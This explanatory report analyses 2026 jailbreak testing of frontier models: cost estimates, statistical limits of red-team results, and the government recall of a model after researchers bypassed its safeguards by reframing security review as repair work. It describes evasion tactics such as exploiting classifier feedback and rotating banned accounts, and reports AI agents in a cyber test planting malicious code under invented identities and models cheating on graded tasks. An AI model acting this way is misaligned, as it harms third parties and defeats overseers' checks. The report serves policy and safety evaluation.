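Before Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, outside testers in its own bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak, according to Value The Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model*. Within days of the release, people claimed to have jailbroken it. One claim included a leaked copy of the system prompt, which is not a jailbreak in itself. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied that a hacker's much-publicised attack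 was a real jailbreak. Both sides could have described the same event accurately, because a model can give a startling answer that contains nothing the safeguards were meant to block.

A less disputed count comes from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme that keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks. When 0DIN tried the catalogue on three Claude models, 130 of the jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

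The fall from 130 to 91 is good evidence of progress against known attacks. The fall to 11 is less certain, because Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished, and 0DIN expected the number to rise once it could resume. A catalogue also favours newer models, as OpenAI's fixed prompts do, because its entries were chosen for working against older ones. An entry that works may not be universal or concern anything very dangerous. Still, the 11 old jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 show that it wasn't immune.

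Automated attacks produced similar results. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of attempts to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three AI judges rechecked every apparent success and decided by majority vote. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request's wording in a fixed way hardly ever worked any more. Most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's responses, which fits what Nasr and colleagues found.

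### What a universal jailbreak costs

FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of four leading models, described earlier, also estimated what jailbreaks cost. Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 combinations of known techniques. They chose 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

The team tested the attacks using a set of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattack. Half the requests asked for dangerous technical details without giving a reason, and half were openly malicious. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others, and if it passed again, on all 72 in that field. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72, or 75%.

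| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The red-teamer's experience made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations the red-teamer chose were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. But the red-teamer and the random search did best in the same fields, which suggests that the red-teamer was exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new kinds. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the combinations to any particular model, so someone who focused on one of the weaker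 models could probably do better.

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is what FAR.AI spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. In cyber alone the average was $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to be reasonably sure it's reliable, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of screening combinations cheaply, testing the promising ones properly and stopping at the first that works. Excluding biology, where the random search found nothing for either model, that cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. All these estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than as prices.

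The $14,000 is a minimum rather than a measured cost, because the search found no combination that worked. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would succeed. An attacker picking at random would then have to try more than 300 combinations on average to find one that works, and FAR.AI calculated the minimum cost of doing so. If it had tested twice as many combinations and still found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled, even with the same models. Grok 4.5 gets the same figure in biology as Fable 5 because the search failed there too. So "over a hundredfold" is a fair description of the gap between the weakest and strongest models in this test, but nobody knows how much it would cost to break the strongest.

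Counting successes was also difficult. FAR.AI used automated graders to check that each answer gave real help, stuck to the question and contained at least half of the harmful points on a checklist. When team members labelled 600 responses by hand, they found that the graders had counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes but had missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology.

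This could affect the biology results. If the graders miss a third of successful answers, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The graders would probably miss fewer answers from a very effective jailbreak, because those answers would be more complete, and the same test found some biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the fact that it found none for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than it looks. The graders' mistakes are much less likely to explain the gap between companies. In a separate check of 200 responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the final review found no successful jailbreak that the graders had missed.

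Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly all the openly malicious requests. With one, they surprisingly answered these almost as readily as the purely technical requests. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI discussed this result in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Developers may not bother to harden models against stated bad intentions, since an attacker can leave them out. But an attacker's purpose becomes difficult to hide over a long project, so a jailbroken model that ignores it misses a useful warning sign.

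### Why one test finds nothing and another succeeds within hours

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI had found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours and several for GPT-5.6. Some of the difference may be due to repairs, because FAR.AI tested both models after OpenAI had a chance to block the attacks UK AISI reported. Their methods also differed. FAR.AI prepared its attacks in advance and didn't revise them based on how a model responded, while UK AISI's experts could keep adjusting theirs and could see how the safeguards reacted.

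Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is much longer than the hours UK AISI reported for GPT-5.6, but an outsider would have no inside information and might have to start without UK AISI's accumulated tools. In the summer of 2026, a universal jailbreak of a leading model plausibly took hours for a specialist team with privileged access and weeks for a skilled individual without it. FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

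People who do this work disagree about where the trend leads. Davies said in December 2025 that the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries, because attackers had found more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. Gleave had spent a decade doubting that anyone would solve the problem, but by the summer of 2026 he had come to think defenders have the advantage in one important case, which is stopping a model from giving detailed help with a clearly harmful project over many exchanges. The attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing, which is much harder than fooling an image classifier once. He is less hopeful about dual-use requests, and UK AISI's repeated success with cyber jailbreaks suggests he is right.

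Rankings of this kind also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI's $58 figure is for Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and may be a poor guide to its successors. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security company's ranking based on different tests, puts the newer Grok 4.7 third with a score of 93.3, not far behind the leader, Claude Sonnet 5, at 98.0.

### Does a jailbroken model keep its abilities?

A jailbreak is less dangerous if it makes the model less capable. Many jailbreaks surround a request with elaborate instructions or put it in a strange form, which can make the model's answer worse. Researchers call this loss in capability a "jailbreak tax".

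Early evidence suggested that the tax could be very heavy. Kristina Nikolić, Florian Tramèr and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained models to refuse mathematics questions, whose answers are easy to check, and then jailbroke them. In the worst case, accuracy dropped by 92%, according to The Cognitive Revolution, so the jailbroken model was nearly always wrong.

The tax has since shrunk. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards, including staff of the British and American institutes. The researchers tested the models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they counted the best result from ten ways of asking, to mimic a persistent attacker. Claude Haiku 4.5, the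 weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible.

The 92% was the worst single case and these figures are averages, so the studies contradict each other less than they appear to. But among the Claude models, the more capable ones could clearly handle a complicated disguise and still have enough capacity left to answer the question. Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets while jailbroken than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Jailbreaking hurt performance more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on questions of recall. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the set that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that demanded the least.

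An average over 28 jailbreaks may also be too reassuring, since an attacker will use the best one available. Zhu and colleagues tested how well each jailbreak got 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifiers. Most got almost none through. Some complicated disguises got through between 52% and 92% of the time, but reduced the model's ability by about a third. UK AISI's automated attack got 92% to 100% of the requests through and reduced the three protected models' ability by less than 5%. In a further test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifier did no more damage to the model's answers than the other versions. Zhu and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe shouldn't count on jailbreaks making it less capable.

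Multiple-choice questions are a limited stand-in for the long, practical help a weapons project would need. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training on an agentic task, and a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Jailbreaks may therefore still substantially reduce performance on long tasks, where a small early mistake can spoil the rest of the work.

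OpenAI, however, found almost no loss on hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the CyberGym tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% under the best jailbreak from the company's enormous automated search. The 40% figure was an average over several jailbreaks, so OpenAI's result is more relevant to an attacker who has the resources to search for the best one.

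## What does a red-team result prove?

When testers break a model's safeguards, they prove that at least one attack works against the version they tested. Failing to break them proves much less, because there may be a working attack that needs more time, skill or luck than the testers had. Developers and governments want to know how likely someone else is to succeed once the model is public, and neither result measures that directly.

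### Hours without a success

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of r per hour, and each hour's search is independent of the rest. The probability that they find none in T hours is e^(−rT), which equals 5% when rT is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If the rate were above 3/T, testers would have less than a 5% chance of finding none in T hours. So when they do find none, 3/T is the 95% upper limit on the rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

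After 4,000 hours without a find, for example, the limit is 3/4,000, or one find every 1,333 hours. If a thousand people each spend 40 hours attacking the system after its release, the test result is still compatible with up to 30 finds in those 40,000 hours. The true number may well be zero, but one find is enough to cause trouble if the finder publishes it.

Doubling the hours of unsuccessful testing only halves the upper limit on how often testers could expect to find a jailbreak. To lower that limit to one per 100,000 hours, they would have to search for 300,000 hours without finding any, which is about 150 years of full-time work for one person. Automated searches try attacks much faster, but they cover only the kinds of attack they can generate.

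Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, a similar attacker working alone for 100 hours could still have up to a 26% chance of finding one. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of the model and that experts were still red-teaming it. Anthropic did not say how many hours the testing had taken, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit from that statement.

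### When the hours aren't alike

The rule treats every hour as equally likely to produce a find, but attackers learn as they go. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours. If everyone needed six hours, and a bounty attracted 1,000 people who each gave up after five, the organiser would record 5,000 hours without a find and calculate a rate of at most one find per 1,667 hours. Yet any participant could have broken the system by staying another hour.

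Attackers also differ in talent. If one person in 1,000 can break a system within a day, a bounty with 400 participants has a 67% chance of including no such person. If 50,000 people try after the system is public, about 50 of them will be able to break it. It therefore makes more sense to count people than hours in a bounty. If all 400 fail, then by the rule of three, up to 0.75% of similar people might still succeed. This estimate may be too optimistic, because a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to resemble the people who enter bounties.

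A null result also covers only the methods that the testers knew. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the 2026 version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, which suggests a rate of at most about one per 570 hours. UK AISI's automated attack of February 2026, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, then broke the deployed classifiers. The earlier testing was a fair measure of resistance to the techniques known at the time, but it couldn't measure resistance to one that nobody had published.

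Finally, the public may not be using the system that the testers attacked. Developers keep adjusting safeguards after release, often to block fewer harmless requests. OpenAI announced with GPT-5.6 that it would keep reducing inconvenience to legitimate users while maintaining high robustness, and Anthropic plans similar refinements to Fable 5's newest classifier. If a developer only makes a threshold stricter, the classifier still blocks everything it blocked before, so earlier tests that found no jailbreak remain informative. But retraining a classifier can open new gaps while closing old ones, so those tests are only weak evidence that the retrained version is robust.

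### Testers who can see inside

When government testers break a model's safeguards, the result overstates how easily attackers could do the same, because testers get help that attackers don't. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let UK AISI read the exact wording of its policies and the safety monitor's reasoning, and see the classifiers' verdicts in real time.

A tester who can see which layer of a system's safeguards stopped a request can work on that layer alone, while an outside attacker may see only that the request failed. A combination lock shows how much this feedback can help. A lock with three dials of ten digits can take 1,000 tries to open, but if it clicks whenever a dial is in the right position, 30 tries are enough because a thief can solve one dial at a time.

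The public version of a system also gives attackers a little feedback. For instance, when Fable 5 notifies a user that a weaker model has taken over, an attacker learns that a classifier stopped the request. Honest users need that information, and the company can't give it to them without also giving it to attackers.

Real attackers also risk bans that testers may not face. OpenAI exempted UK AISI from bans in 2025 and may have done the same for the GPT-5.6 test accounts. An ordinary account that repeatedly triggers the monitors can face closer monitoring, stricter blocking, the loss of some abilities, suspension or a ban. If an attack takes 500 flagged attempts to develop and each account is banned after 20, the attacker needs 25 accounts.

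The size of the discount is a guess, but there are reasons not to make it too large. Careless or disgruntled employees leak secrets, and outsiders can uncover them through patient probing. People were circulating a copy of Fable 5's system prompt within days of the model's release. Motivated attackers also have more time, since a criminal group can work on a public model for as long as it remains available. And nobody needs inside information to copy a published jailbreak.

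Cryptographers have long designed ciphers on the assumption that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. By that standard, a proper test gives testers inside access. Safeguards have no real equivalent of a key, though. A developer can keep its policy wording and its classifier's scores private, but if they leak, it can't replace them as quickly as it could a stolen password.

UK AISI's results on GPT-5.6 look serious, even after allowing generously for the testers' inside access. The jailbroken model appeared to keep its full abilities on public hacking tests, so the jailbreaks produced more than token answers. Testers with inside access can still fail, and their failure is more reassuring than the same failure by outsiders.

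### Does a repair stop the variants?

If a reported attack fails after a repair, the repair works on the one example the developer built it to stop. That is weak evidence that it will stop other versions of the attack, because a classifier can learn the particular features of a reported attack without learning to recognise what made the request harmful.

Anthropic found that Fable 5's new classifier caught the behaviour in the Amazon report over 99% of the time, but it had trained the classifier to target that behaviour, so a high figure was to be expected. The company says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It published no figure for related techniques. The extra false positives in routine coding suggest that the classifier reacts to more than the exact technique in the report, but that doesn't mean it covers the variants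 an attacker would try next.

The evidence for GPT-5.5 had a bigger gap. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak, but the version it gave the institute for retesting had a configuration problem. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card that UK AISI therefore couldn't verify whether the final safeguards worked. The company also says the launch version blocked all "verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks" from its campaigns with other outside testers. That claim doesn't cover UK AISI's attack or any jailbreak that OpenAI had rated as less severe or hadn't confirmed.

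The best public evidence on how well repairs generalise is discouraging. UK AISI succeeded in every round against GPT-5.6. OpenAI mentions "several rounds" without giving a number. If there were three independent rounds, the 95% lower limit on UK AISI's chance of success in each would be 37%, because a lower chance would produce three successes in a row less than 5% of the time. Real rounds aren't independent, because testers carry over what they learn, but a persistent attacker would do the same.

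Testers can check whether a repair also blocks variants of an attack by withholding some of them from the developer. A red team that has found 20 working versions might report ten and keep ten. If the repaired system blocks all the reported versions but only three of the others, the developer has patched the reported examples and left most of the weakness in place. OpenAI's use of an unfamiliar attacker model in its GPT-6 Astra tests was a similar precaution. An institute can run this check only if the company gives it a working copy of the repaired system and enough time before launch. With GPT-5.5, testers lacked a working copy.

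### Who chooses the questions and marks the answers

A success rate depends on what the testers ask. The malicious queries in the GPT-5.5 cyber test came from OpenAI, as did some of the prompts and marking criteria for its biology tests. Outside experts wrote other criteria, which were matched to the company's classification of biological risks. A company's choice of questions does little to weaken the evidence from a successful attack, since the company presumably picked requests it expected its safeguards to stop. The choice matters much more when testers report finding nothing, because the safeguards may fail on questions the company didn't think of.

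Whether a model seems to have improved can also depend on which prompts are used to test it. GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of OpenAI's most severe biology prompts, slightly more than the 4.2% for GPT-5.5. But it wrongly refused only 1.1% of harmless biology prompts, down from 8.3%. Both results are for the model without its outside filters.

The result also depends on how many questions a jailbreak must succeed on to count as universal. If a jailbreak has a 90% chance of working on any given question in an eight-question test, a team that requires success on all eight would catch it in only 43% of tests, while a team that requires a majority would catch it in more than 99%.

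The rate at which safeguards catch single requests is hard to translate into the chance that a long attack succeeds. In a test on new biological threat scenarios, OpenAI's safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers wrote. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-5.6* that whether this is good enough depends on whether an attacker can string together the roughly 7% that the safeguards miss, or push harder than the red-teamers did. If each attempt independently has a 6.5% chance of getting through, a project that needs ten answers will take about 154 attempts on average, and the safeguards will catch 144 of them. So a 93.5% catch rate could be excellent if the system bans people quickly but poor if it lets them keep trying.

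OpenAI makes a related argument about hacking, which can take many steps. A jailbreak that has to be reinvented for each step is of little use. With a 90% chance of success at each of 100 steps, an attacker would complete them all about three times in 100,000. With a 99% chance, the attacker would succeed more than one time in three. Thezvi largely accepts this but sees a wide range of jailbreaks between those that work on everything and those that work once. One exchange with an AI agent can also last for hours or days. OpenAI's argument also fails if attackers can automate the search for a new jailbreak at each step.

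Automated graders introduce errors, which have a larger effect in tests that allow many attempts. In one of OpenAI's tests of the model alone, the score reflects the worst result over the attempts allowed. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of being marked as harmful at least once in 100 attempts. OpenAI expects the results to vary more as attackers get more attempts, and describes them as "directional rather than definitive". It also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and questions change.

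Graders that check whether a task is finished can also go wrong because some models cheat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. In METR's results, which thezvi quotes, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR was testing ability, not safeguards, but anyone running a jailbreak test that counts completed hacking tasks must also choose how to score cheating. UK AISI saw the model attempt to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests.

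The institutes know about these problems. UK AISI has published a statistical framework for checking how reliable automated graders are, and a free tool that continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. Both make a measured rate more trustworthy, but neither covers anything the testers didn't think to test.

### How independent are the testers?

The testing is voluntary, and in September 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing. The decision caused concern within the British government, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". A later test could still find weaknesses, but too late for Anthropic to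 fix them before release.

A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had disclosed the incident in which AI agents acted against real people during a cyber test. Of the 19 unauthorised actions it recorded, 17 involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards and allowed internet access, and said the set-up didn't reflect commercial use. Ticong's report doesn't show that Anthropic withheld the next model because of this disclosure, and that month the White House was also asking companies to hold models back from British testers. The episode does show that UK AISI will publish results a company would rather not see, which is a risk because the same company decides whether the institute gets its next model.

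If companies choose which models to submit, the public record is also a biased sample. A company that expects a bad result can skip the test, and outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether it did so for that reason or because of a scheduling or legal problem.

Companies often publish the findings too, including some failures, as OpenAI's system cards show. But the company chooses how much detail to give. Readers can't tell from "often developed within hours" how many jailbreaks or testers there were, or how the times changed from round to round. By late October 2026, UK AISI's list of publications included a post on GPT-5.5's cyber abilities, but none devoted to the safeguards of GPT-5.6 or Fable 5.

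US CAISI's praise for Fable 5's old and new safeguards is the clearest example of a finding that reaches the public through the company. Anthropic reported it without saying how many hours the researchers spent, what attackers they had in mind, or how many jailbreaks they found. The praise is also rather odd evidence for the repair, because it applies equally to both versions and so doesn't show that the new one is better.

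The government gave different public reasons for lifting its export controls on the model. The Commerce Department's letter of 30 June cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and to work with the government on releases, according to Cyber Security News (2026). It also relied on an updated evaluation by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security of "diversion risk", the danger that a technology will reach people the controls are meant to keep it from. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to this evaluation in the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. These statements neither confirm nor contradict the praise Anthropic reported.

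US CAISI belongs to the same department that had restricted the product it was testing. It has no commercial stake in the result, but it isn't independent of the government's position. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* noted that the June executive order divided model testing among several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, instead of giving US CAISI the central role. This may make the tests less dependent on one small institute's relations with the companies, but it is unlikely to make the results more public, because the NSA usually discloses little.

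In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that because UK AISI couldn't check the final version in the GPT-5.5 tests, the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and the company was "grading its own homework". He accepted that the updated safeguards might be robust and that monitoring and bans gave extra protection. But he objected that no outsider could confirm that the safeguards were robust, and that OpenAI would have had no obligation to listen if one had found a problem.

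UK AISI says it aims to inform governments and help developers, which suggests a reply to Hashim's criticism. By those aims, a test succeeds when an attack leads to a repair, and the institute never certified GPT-5.5 as safe. This reply is fair but limited. The testing of GPT-5.6 also partly addressed the first half of the criticism, because UK AISI was able to attack the system again after repairs. The second half still stands. The decision to release GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's, and the company went ahead, perhaps reasonably, even though UK AISI expected more jailbreaks like those it had found.

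## When is a jailbreak serious enough to withdraw a model?

OpenAI decided for itself to release GPT-5.6, but a few weeks earlier the US government had overruled a similar decision by Anthropic. Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch, because of a government order prompted by a reported jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Officials called the jailbreak a threat to national security and Anthropic called it narrow and minor, but they had no common scale for comparing those judgements.

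### Release, recall and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government the date several times and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got cyber help from Fable 5 that the safeguards should have blocked. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary about the report, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

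Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. It may not have acted entirely on its own initiative, since an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. On one call, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a bad decision. The written order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not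 check nationality, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend. On 26 June, the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government could approve the organisations that would use it.

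### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon has not published its report. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who was shown the report by Anthropic. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes her description of the experiment. The researchers used open-source programs with known flaws and new programs they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

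Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned only that Fable 5 had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Fable 5's classifiers should block exploit writing as high-risk, so the jailbreak went somewhat further than the first statement suggested. But every other model that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also find the vulnerabilities.

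This comparison is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing dangerous out of Fable 5, but weaker evidence about what someone else could have got with the same technique. If weaker models can find every flaw in a test, the test is too easy to show whether Fable 5 would have found harder ones. To learn that, someone would have to try the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its announcement includes no results from such a test.

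### The government's case

The best argument for the order is precautionary. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only Fable 5's safeguards kept its users from accessing hacking abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. When a trusted partner reports an easy way past one of those safeguards, officials cannot know within hours how much it unlocks. Suspending the service in the meantime is reversible, unlike an attack on a hospital or a bank.

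Precaution supports a short pause for testing much more strongly than a suspension that continues after reassuring tests. To use invented numbers, suppose officials thought on Friday that there was a 5% chance that the technique unlocked Mythos-level hacking, which would cause $20 billion of damage. The expected loss from leaving the model online would be $1 billion, which could easily exceed the cost of a weekend's suspension. If weekend tests then lowered their estimate to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to $20 million.

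David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had first asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware, the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the problem. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access.

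A fix on 12 June was probably unrealistic, since Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days later. Anthropic might have been able to tighten its old classifier at once, but this would have blocked many more ordinary programming requests. Otherwise, the choice was between leaving the model up and taking it down.

The government also had some reason to doubt Fable 5's safeguards before Amazon called. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites the model's system card, which reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic maintained on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but skilled attackers could evidently make some progress.

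A more alarming reason appeared only in the press. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Real use by a hostile state would justify a much stronger response than a laboratory demonstration. But the suspicion adds little to the case without evidence, and Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson also said the White House had never raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company.

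Even if the government was right to act, an order against foreign nationals was a strange way to do it, because it does nothing to stop an American criminal from using a jailbreak. The order took Fable 5 away from everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users were vetted defenders. They had less need of a jailbreak because their version had fewer safeguards.

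### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected that no company could meet the government's standard. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, a claim the evidence in earlier sections supports. If one such jailbreak were enough for a recall, Anthropic said, new releases would essentially stop at every leading developer. An administration official partly answered this objection, telling Axios that other models did not pose a comparable threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

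That answer limits the standard to one company until its competitors catch up. The same official said that any model at or above the Mythos level would have to go through the administration, which wanted to make sure that the government's national security systems were ready. Another person described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". Ten days before the recall, President Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary testing, which includes a clause against interpreting it as authority for mandatory licensing.

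Anthropic could also argue that fixing the jailbreak made the model less useful to defenders, even though the jailbreak had given attackers nothing of value. Moussouris told Axios that the Amazon researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what defenders normally ask, and that every AI model must be able to help with such requests. The fix added false positives in routine coding but made little difference to who could find the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the fallback model, Opus 4.8, can find them too. The fix is valuable only if attackers could also have used the technique to find harder flaws.

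The recall had serious drawbacks. Anthropic said Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it, and several European politicians called the shutdown proof that their countries needed AI they controlled. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that recall orders could make developers less open with the government about their models.

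The weak point in Anthropic's position is how easily the researchers succeeded. The company had described Fable 5's safeguards as its strongest ever, yet an everyday request got around them. Anthropic explained that the request fell within the safety margin, where an occasional miss does little damage. That explanation is reasonable if the technique could not get past the safeguards on requests outside the margin, but this has not been tested.

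The two sides disagreed less about principle than their statements suggest. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as it does so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. On the evidence now public, the government could defend a pause of a few days while experts tested the technique. The full suspension is much harder to defend, although most of the evidence against it comes from Anthropic, which wanted it lifted.

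### What the government never explained

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out soon afterwards. The article identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for any activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Before this order, it had never used one to bar every foreign national from a product previously free of export controls. Amazon's report concerned software flaws, and the department has not explained what connection it saw between them and weapons of mass destruction.

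This silence left room for suspicion about motives. In February 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms allowing use for "all lawful purposes", citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Sacks denied that the order was linked to that dispute. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order targeted Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security.

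It is also unclear what the other five companies told officials. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, but CNAS wrote that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had reportedly jailbroken the model. Several independent jailbreaks would have made the government's case much stronger, because if many people can find a fault within three days, criminals probably will too.

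CNAS proposed a standing process for the next incident, run by US CAISI and the National Security Agency. Their staff would reproduce a reported jailbreak and its variants, try it on other companies' models, rate its severity and decide what information to release. Depending on the rating, the response could be a patch, a broader correction to the safeguards, identity checks for users or, in the most serious cases, an end to public access. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would help against attackers using any model.

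Testers could have addressed most of the dispute over Fable 5 by reproducing the jailbreak and trying it on other models, and the first results could have come quickly. By the evening of the order, Anthropic said it had confirmed that GPT-5.5 could do what the report described. A neutral tester with access to Mythos 5 could have made the same check over the weekend and tried the technique on harder flaws.

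### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

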